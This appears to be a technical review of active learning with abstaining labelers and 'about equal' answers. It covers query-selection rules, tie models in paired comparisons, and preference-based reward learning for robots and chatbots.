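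The learner maintains one probability distribution over possible classifiers and another over possible patterns of abstention. A label updates both, while an abstention updates only the second. Write a for the estimated probability that the labeler will decline an example, and p_y for the probability that its label is y. The learner asks about the example with the largest value of

1 − a² − (1 − a)² · (sum of p_y² over all labels)

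This is the probability that two independent predictions of the labeler's response would differ, so the rule favors examples whose response is hard to predict. For an example with two equally likely labels, the value is 0.50 if the labeler is certain to answer, 0.67 if the labeler declines a third of the time, and 0.50 if the labeler declines two-thirds of the time. The rule would therefore choose an example that the labeler declines half the time over one that the labeler always answers. That makes sense if the learner will work with the same labeler again, but less so if it only needs a good classifier now.

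Nguyen and colleagues prove that this rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible value on average, and that a similar rule does so in the worst case. Value here means how far the learner has narrowed down the labels and the abstention pattern together. The guarantee doesn't apply to the classifier's accuracy, and it doesn't show that the learner needs fewer questions to reach a given accuracy.

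They tested both rules on sorting newsgroup posts by topic, with a budget of 300 questions. How much the rules helped depended on which posts the labeler declined:

| Posts the labeler declined | Abstention rates at which learning the pattern helped |
|---|---|
| Posts on unrelated topics | Above 40% |
| Easy posts, far from the boundary | Above 50% |
| Hard posts, near the boundary | 20–40% |

When the abstention rate on hard posts was outside that middle range, neither these rules nor ordinary active learning did much better than choosing posts at random. At low rates, learning the pattern of abstentions helps little. At high rates, the labeler withholds the labels near the boundary that active learning would normally use.

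The rules did much better on hard posts when the learner started with a good estimate of the abstention pattern. That estimate came from the labeler's actual abstentions on the whole training set, which a developer wouldn't have for a new annotator but might have for a returning one.

The model also assumes that the abstention pattern is independent of the classifier, which is reasonable when a labeler skips posts on unrelated topics. But when the labeler skips hard posts near the boundary, each abstention is evidence of where the boundary is, and the model doesn't use that evidence.

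### What an unanswered question reveals

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, build this evidence into the model. Write r for the probability that the labeler answers a question, and J for the Fisher information in the label. For a classifier with a single parameter, the information from asking the question is

r · J + r(1 − r) · q²

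where q is the rate at which the log-odds of getting an answer change with that parameter. The first term is the information in the label, multiplied by the chance of receiving it. The other term is the information in whether the labeler responds at all. It is zero if the labeler is certain to answer or certain to abstain, just as a comparison with a foregone conclusion reveals nothing about the gap between two items.

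The learner can use the second term only if it can separate the difficulty of a question from the labeler's habits. A labeler may decline because the question is close to the cut-off or because they decline often. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan describe these habits with extra parameters, such as a general willingness to answer and a sensitivity to difficulty, and then subtract from q whatever part a change in habits could explain equally well. If nothing is left, the abstentions add no information about the classifier.

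Suppose the learner asks about only two points. Some combination of willingness and sensitivity will match any two answer rates, so the rates give no information about the cut-off. With more points, the learner can compare two that should be equally hard, one on each side of its estimated cut-off. If the labeler declines more often on the left, the true cut-off is probably further left, whatever the labeler's habits.

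In a simulation with a cut-off of 0.3, the labeler answered 86% of the easiest questions and 16% of those at the cut-off. The most useful place to ask was 1.22, well away from the cut-off, where the labeler would answer 45% of the time. A rule that ignored abstentions selected 0.57, where the labeler would answer only 18% of the time.

The simulations compared several rules for choosing questions. The labeler answered 40% of questions on average in each setting, but the link between abstention and difficulty varied. The table gives the error rate above the lowest one achievable, in percentage points, after 900 questions:

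| Rule for choosing questions | Abstention unrelated to difficulty | Moderately related | Strongly related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.098 | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| Most uncertain label | 0.052 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| Value of the label times the chance of an answer | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.018 |
| Full rule, including the value of the response | 0.055 | 0.036 | 0.017 |

When abstention was strongly related to difficulty, asking about the most uncertain cases worked worse than choosing questions at random, because the labeler answered only about 20% of them. Most of the improvement in that setting came from considering how likely the labeler was to answer, and also considering the value of the response made little further difference.

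To measure that added value, Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan also ran the full rule without using the response term to choose questions, leaving everything else the same. Including the term lowered the error in all six settings where abstention was related to difficulty, but the difference was statistically clear only in the moderate setting with 900 questions, where it was about 0.011 percentage points. Abstentions may help more when the learner fits the classifier than when it chooses questions. Every rule in the table used the abstentions for fitting, and even randomly chosen questions gave a much lower error when abstention was related to difficulty.

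They then replayed the responses of ten human annotators to 2,999 consumer complaints, which the learner had to sort into six product categories. The annotators answered 97.2% of the complaints that were easiest for a classifier and 82.7% of the hardest tenth. Abstention rose with difficulty, but steepness requires annotators to always abstain on the hardest cases, and these annotators abstained on only 17.3% of the hardest tenth. Abstentions this rare also carry little information. At an answer rate of 82.7%, r(1 − r) is 0.14, compared with a maximum of 0.25.

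After a starting sample of 300 complaints, the error rates were

| Rule for choosing questions | 150 more questions | 600 more questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| Most uncertain label | 24.6% | 23.5% |
| Value of the label times the chance of an answer | 25.8% | 23.2% |
| Full rule | 25.8% | 23.1% |

With the small budget, asking about the most uncertain complaints worked best. With 600 questions, the full rule beat the rule without the response term by 0.12 percentage points, which remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But the two rules also computed the information from labels differently, so the response term may not explain the whole difference. The improvement was significant for only one individual annotator.

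The replay also made learning easier than real annotation would. Whenever an annotator responded, the researchers gave the learner the correct category instead of the annotator's answer, to match their theory's assumption that labels are never wrong.

### From labels to comparisons

Paired comparisons can also be used to search for a cut-off. Suppose someone likes coffee less the sweeter it is, and a learner wants to find how much sugar makes them like it exactly as much as a cup of tea. Each question compares the tea with coffee of a different sweetness. Ties should be most common near the cut-off, where the person is indifferent between the two drinks, so they can serve the same purpose as abstentions do for Yan and colleagues. An abstention from someone who has never tasted the tea would not work in the same way, because it does not depend on how close the coffee is to the cut-off.

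The theorems of Yan and colleagues apply to such a search if the judge meets their assumptions. But a judge who follows the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model doesn't meet the steepness assumption. Under both models, the tie rate for equally good items is below 100%, and it hardly changes when the items differ slightly. With θ = 2 in the Rao-Kupper model, the tie rate is 33.33% for equally good items and 33.26% when the strength difference is 0.1. Over the same range, the gap between the stronger item's win and loss rates grows from zero to 4.4 percentage points.

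For such a judge, a learner should therefore use the wins and losses to find the point of indifference. Halving the error then takes about four times as many questions, with or without a tie option, whereas it would take about 16 times as many if the learner used only the tie rate. The tie option can still reduce the number of questions by a fixed proportion, as the Fisher information calculation for an even match showed.

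Ties can help much more if the judge has a sharp threshold and no noise. Suppose a judge compares Luce's 401 cups of coffee with the tea, reports a tie for every cup within 20 steps of indifference, and is consistent about all the others. The learner can find each end of the band of ties by binary search in at most nine questions. If the threshold is the same in both directions, the middle of the band is the point of indifference. If the judge had to choose, the answers inside the band would be guesses, and the learner would have to repeat questions to find its ends.

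In *Comparison Based Learning from Weak Oracles*, Kazemi, Chen and colleagues (2018) study comparisons directly, searching for a person's favorite film by asking which of two films is closer to it. The person may decline if neither film is much closer, but never gives a wrong answer. They prove that the expected number of questions is close to the entropy of the target multiplied by a factor that depends on how the films are spread out. For 1,024 equally likely films, the entropy is 10 bits. A person who always answers correctly also fits their model, so the theorem shows that such abstentions needn't add many questions, but not that they save any.

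Most judgments depend on more than one feature. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) considers a judge who scores items by a weighted sum of m features. If the learner chooses which items to compare and repeats each question until the majority answer is reliable, the number of reliable answers it needs grows like (m − 1) · log(√(m − 1)/(2ε)), or roughly one binary search for each feature after the first. The proof covers only forced choices. A learner could replace each search with the algorithm of Yan and colleagues, but the larger saving would again depend on steepness.

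*Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) proves that asking which of two examples ranks higher doesn't reduce the number of labels needed to find a threshold on a line, because comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores. For the same reason, a labeling form needs a separate question to identify "both bad" cases.

When the goal is to find the best of several items, recording ties can even make the task harder. Bengs, Haddenhorst and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences*, give an item one point for every opponent against which a win is the most likely outcome, and half a point for every opponent against which a tie is the most likely outcome. The learner looks for an item with the most points. In the worst case, the number of comparisons grows like

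(n²/Δ²) · log(1/δ)

whether or not judges can report ties. Here n is the number of items, δ is the allowed chance of error, and Δ measures how clearly the most likely outcome of each pair stands out. With ties, Δ is the gap between the two most likely outcomes.

That gap can be very small even if one item is clearly better. Suppose A beats B in 40% of comparisons, ties in 38% and loses in 22%. Separating the win rate from the loss rate by two standard errors takes about 70 comparisons, but separating it from the tie rate takes about 7,800. The learner needs to distinguish wins from ties only because the scoring rule gives a full point for a win and half a point for a tie. If the preferences are also transitive in a suitable sense, a modified algorithm reduces the number of comparisons needed for n items from order n² to about n log n.

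## Does an "about equal" answer help when people teach a reward function?

In simulations, robots need fewer questions to learn what a person wants when the person can answer "about equal". There is little evidence from real people. Researchers who select pairs of chatbot answers for training usually work with data that can't record a tie.

### Questions that nobody can answer

A learner that chooses its own questions tends to ask about the pairs it is least sure of, and people often can't tell the two options in those pairs apart. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a household robot that needs to know how fast to reach for a plate. It knows only that the best speed is between 0 and 10 meters per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better would halve the range, but nobody could see the difference. Asking about 2 or 8 would also halve the range,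 and most people could answer.

The robot may be unable to predict an answer because it doesn't know what the person wants, or because the person has no clear preference. Volume removal, a popular rule for choosing questions, treats both cases alike. For each possible answer, it averages the answer's probability over all the reward functions that are still plausible. The question's score is then

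1 − (sum of the squared average probabilities)

When a question has only two possible answers, its score can't exceed 1/2, and every question whose answers are equally likely reaches that limit. A question that shows the person the same movement twice also reaches it, so this useless question gets the highest possible score.

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the largest information gain:

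information gain = (uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's reward function)

A question comparing two identical movements gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information. A question gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit if the robot can't predict the answer but the person is certain of it.

### Adding the answer "about equal"

Bıyık and colleagues allow ties by using the Rao-Kupper model, but they call the threshold δ instead of α. They set δ to 1 in their simulations, so two equally good movements tie 46% of the time.

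Suppose the robot knows that one of two movements is better by a certain gap, but has no idea which. The information gain is then

| Strength difference | Forced choice | With "about equal" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.007 bits | 0.008 bits |
| 1 | 0.16 bits | 0.18 bits |
| 3 | 0.72 bits | 0.77 bits |

The choice of question matters far more here than the tie option does. Increasing the gap from 0.2 to 3 multiplies the information by about 100, while the tie option adds 6% to 15%.

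A tie adds no information in this example because the robot already knows the size of the gap. A tie can add information when the movements differ in several ways. Suppose one path is two seconds faster but passes ten centimeters closer to a vase. If the person calls the two paths about equal, the robot learns that the person values one second about as much as five centimeters of clearance. A forced choice would show only whether the person probably values a second at more or less than that.

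Bıyık and colleagues also point out that, with the "about equal" option, a question comparing identical movements is no longer the best possible one under volume removal. This is only narrowly true with δ = 1, where that question scores 0.64 out of a possible 0.67, while a question that the person can answer with certainty scores at most 0.5. With δ = log 2, all three answers to the useless question are equally likely, so it is again one of the best.

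The simulations covered four tasks: an abstract control problem, a self-driving car, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches around obstacles. Each task used 100 simulated people with randomly chosen reward functions. Learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks, with or without the tie option. The tie option also reduced wrong answers, and it still helped when the robot had to estimate each person's threshold along with the reward function.

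The tie option might help only because it reduces wrong answers. To check, Bıyık and colleagues ran the simulations twice with the option available, once using the ties and once ignoring them. Using the ties made very little difference in the abstract control problem, but it improved learning for the car, the tossing robot and the arm, so the ties themselves were informative in those three tasks.

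The simulated people followed the same model of ties that the robot used to interpret their answers. When they had to choose, they followed their faint impressions instead of guessing. The earlier formula for that case puts the information gain from the tie option at about 15% for an even match with a tie rate of 46%. The gain would be larger if people guessed.

The user study didn't test the "about equal" option, because every question was a forced choice. Fifteen people taught the simulated car and tossing robot, and twelve taught a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule for each robot. They found the information-gain questions easier, and they preferred the behavior that the car and the tossing robot learned from those questions. After each question they reported whether they could tell the movements apart, but these reports served only to compare the two rules.

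Newer work doesn't always include an "about equal" answer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) extends information gain to neural-network reward models but allows only two answers. Zhou and Biyik note that each answer then provides at most one bit. A third answer would raise the limit to 1.58 bits, though close comparisons provide far less than the limit in both cases.

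### Teachers that report ties or skip questions

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of simulated teachers for testing how robots learn from comparisons of short clips. One teacher is perfect and always picks the clip with the higher true reward, and each of the others has one human weakness. Two of them treat hard questions differently:

- The Equal teacher reports a tie if the two clips' total rewards differ by less than a threshold. The reward model trains on this answer with a label of 0.5.
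- The Skip teacher declines to answer if neither clip's total reward reaches a threshold, and the learner discards the question.

Skipping here means "both bad", so a skip doesn't indicate whether the clips are equal. A person can skip two poor clips even when one is better, and can leave two equally excellent clips unskipped.

On the hardest walking task, with a simulated four-legged robot, learners did better with the Equal and Skip teachers than with the perfect one. A likely reason is that the perfect teacher picks a winner even when the difference is tiny, and the Bradley-Terry loss then keeps widening the gap between the predicted rewards. Mistaken answers did more harm, and a teacher that gave them 10% of the time often led to poor results.

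Lee and colleagues also used the Equal teacher to compare ways of choosing questions, with a budget of 2,000 questions. Asking about the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain produced more ties than choosing pairs at random, yet the robot walked better in the end. Such pairs can therefore be worth asking about even if many answers are ties. But this teacher reports every near-tie correctly, whereas most people in the potato-chip tests named a favorite between identical chips.

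Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Type Preference Learning*, train on ties in another way. They add a penalty to the usual loss for every tied pair:

penalty = w · (predicted reward of clip A − predicted reward of clip B)²

The weight w was usually 0.05. At that weight, the penalty pushes the two predicted rewards together less strongly than a label of 0.5 does when they differ a little, and more strongly when they differ a lot. If they differ by 1, the strength is 0.10 with the penalty and 0.23 with the label. If they differ by 10, it is 1.0 with the penalty and 0.5 with the label.

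They added this penalty to four existing methods and tested each on ten tasks with the Equal teacher, using between 200 and 1,000 questions. The average reward rose by 27.34% over eight of the tasks. A few large gains account for much of this increase, and the median of the 32 results is about 17%.

Liu, Xu and colleagues left two tasks out of the average because the gains were extreme. In one, where a ball has to reach the center of an area, the average gain was 40,490% because the original methods had learned almost nothing. One of them scored 1.25 without the penalty and 677 with it, compared with 897 for a robot trained on the true reward. Fewer than 20 of the teacher's 400 answers picked a better clip. The ties showed that clips in which the ball never arrives are all worth the same, whereas the original reward models had given them different scores.

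The other extreme gain, 3,188% on a hopping task, is much less meaningful. It comes mainly from one method whose score rose from 0.17 to 20, still far below the 254 reached by training on the true reward.

Many of the informative ties in the ball task were between two failures, and the Skip teacher would have discarded them. But the experiment doesn't show that the squared penalty beats half-win coding, because Liu, Xu and colleagues describe the comparison methods as learning mainly from decisive answers. All the answers also came from a simulated teacher.

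### Avoiding pairs that people can't tell apart

A learner can also use ties to decide what to ask next. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) first measured when people can tell two walking styles apart. Five people watched 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot. For each pair, they said which video was closer to a reference video in body height and tilt, or answered "can't decide". They chose "can't decide" for about 60% of the most similar pairs and never for the least similar. When they picked a video, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity.

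People comparing the robot videos used the tie option about twice as often as the consumers who tasted identical potato chips, but the video comparisons had a correct answer, while the chip tests asked for people's own taste. The accuracy figure also doesn't indicate how people would have judged the pairs they called undecidable, since they never had to choose between those.

The training method, DAPPER, uses "about equal" answers to train a second network, which predicts whether a person could tell two walking styles apart. The reward model trains only on wins and losses. DAPPER then shows people more of the pairs that the second network predicts are easy to tell apart. It also gives the robot extra reward for walking in ways that are easy to tell apart from its earlier styles. After each update of the reward model, the robot learns to walk again from scratch, because small changes to a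 single walking style produce clips that look alike.

Kadokawa and colleagues tested DAPPER with a simulated annotator, whose thresholds for calling a tie they based on the human answers. They report that it needs about a tenth as many questions as earlier methods. With the widest band of ties, it needed less than a third as many questions as a version without the extra reward, and a standard method failed to learn within 2,000 questions. But DAPPER also did better when the threshold was zero and there were no ties to avoid, so some of the saving comes from the greater variety of walking styles.

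They also replaced the annotator with GPT-5 and gave it frames from the videos. Such models rarely answer "can't decide" when they should, so the researchers told it to run a statistical test on its own measurements and report a tie if neither difference was significant. With DAPPER's questions, 24% of the pairs were undecidable and 85% of the other labels were correct, compared with 47% and 62% for the standard method's questions.

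DAPPER doesn't train its reward model on ties, although they helped in three of Bıyık and colleagues' tasks. It could use its second network to choose the questions and also train the reward model on the ties that remain, but Kadokawa and colleagues didn't test this combination.

### Small margins or large ones?

Researchers disagree about whether close pairs of chatbot answers are the best or the worst to train on. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) found that labeling pairs with small DPO reward margins generally worked better than labeling pairs with large margins or random pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) found that training on only the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins beat training on all the data in more than 67.5% of cases.

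Other studies favor large margins. *Less is More* (2025) gives low priority to any pair with a small margin on even one of several measures. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 30 language models and asked an AI judge to compare the two answers with the largest plausible difference in quality. They matched or beat the results from earlier data sets with as little as one-sixth of the labeled data.

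Part of the disagreement is about which margin to measure. The implicit margin is the DPO reward margin, while the explicit margin comes from a separate reward model or judge. A small implicit margin means that the model hasn't learned to separate the answers. A small explicit margin means that they are about equally good. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) shows that the two often give conflicting advice, and recommends pairs on which they differ:

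| Explicit margin | Implicit margin | What the pair can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | A clear preference that the model hasn't learned |
| Large | Large | Little, because the model already agrees |
| Small | Small | Little, because there is hardly any preference to learn |
| Small | Large | That the two answers are nearly equal |

The last row needs a tie label because calling the answer the model already ranks higher the winner would widen the margin further. Pairs like this were also the most useful in tie training.

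Noise in the labels also affects which pairs are most informative. Suppose a reward has one unknown weight, and two answers differ by x in the feature that it multiplies. If the labeler follows the Bradley-Terry model and picks the better answer with probability p, the Fisher information about the weight is p(1 − p)x². This is largest when the strength difference is 2.4, where the labeler is right 92% of the time. Closer pairs produce too many wrong labels, and more distant ones produce labels that the learner could have predicted. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' advice to prefer moderate gaps. If the labeler never errs, the best questions are instead as close to the boundary as possible. A reward model that always picks the higher-scoring answer never errs in this sense, so experiments that use one as the labeler can make close pairs look more useful than they would be with people.

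The amount of data also affects the best margin. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on two sets of scores that ranked the answers identically, but only one set spaced them evenly. Even spacing gave much higher accuracy with few comparisons, especially on the closest pairs. The difference shrank with more data.

Close pairs may still be useful for training by imitation. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback have scores less than 1.0 apart. They trained DPO models on 5,000 pairs at each of three levels of difficulty, and the results got worse as the pairs got closer. The closest pairs did help when the model learned to imitate the preferred answer instead. Imitating either answer is safe if both are good, so this result doesn't show that the label carried information. They didn't try recording the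 closest pairs as ties, which would show whether the trouble comes from the pairs or from forcing a winner on them.

Selecting pairs may also bring no benefit. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that picks the prompts on which the model is least certain, then the pairs of its own answers with the largest implicit margins. With reward models and GPT-5 models as judges, the method was no better than choosing pairs at random, and each round took about 20 times as long. This is possibly in part because DPO makes only small updates on such pairs when the judge agrees with the model. The method did prevent some collapses in general ability in Gemma-2B, the most fragile model tested. Melikidze and colleagues also chose pairs with large gaps, but they predicted the gaps with a separate reward model and chose among answers from 30 models.

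### How many labels does this save?

The reported savings measure different things. Qi and colleagues' method can rank the pairs only after the winning answers are known, so it shortens training but saves no labels. The one-sixth figure in *ActiveUltraFeedback* refers to an AI judge's labels, and DAPPER's one-tenth refers to a simulated annotator's answers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) also reports learning from fewer labels on real preference data than existing selection methods need. None of these results isolates the effect of a tie option.

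The studies also define cost differently. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) counts one unit for each judgment of a pair on one quality, such as helpfulness, and notes that this would be wrong if an annotator could judge all the qualities at once. Bıyık and colleagues let the cost vary by question and stop asking when no question is worth its cost, but they didn't base the costs on how long people took to answer. A skipped question also takes time, even though it adds nothing to the training data.

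None of these experiments compares a forced choice, a tie option and a skip option while giving people the same total time for each. DAPPER's participants took about seven seconds per answer with "can't decide" available. At that speed, for evenly matched items that tie a third of the time, the tie option would yield more information in the same time if a forced choice took the same people more than 4.7 seconds, assuming they guess when unsure. The threshold is 5.9 seconds if they follow a faint impression, and 10.5 seconds if they could have chosen as reliably as usual.
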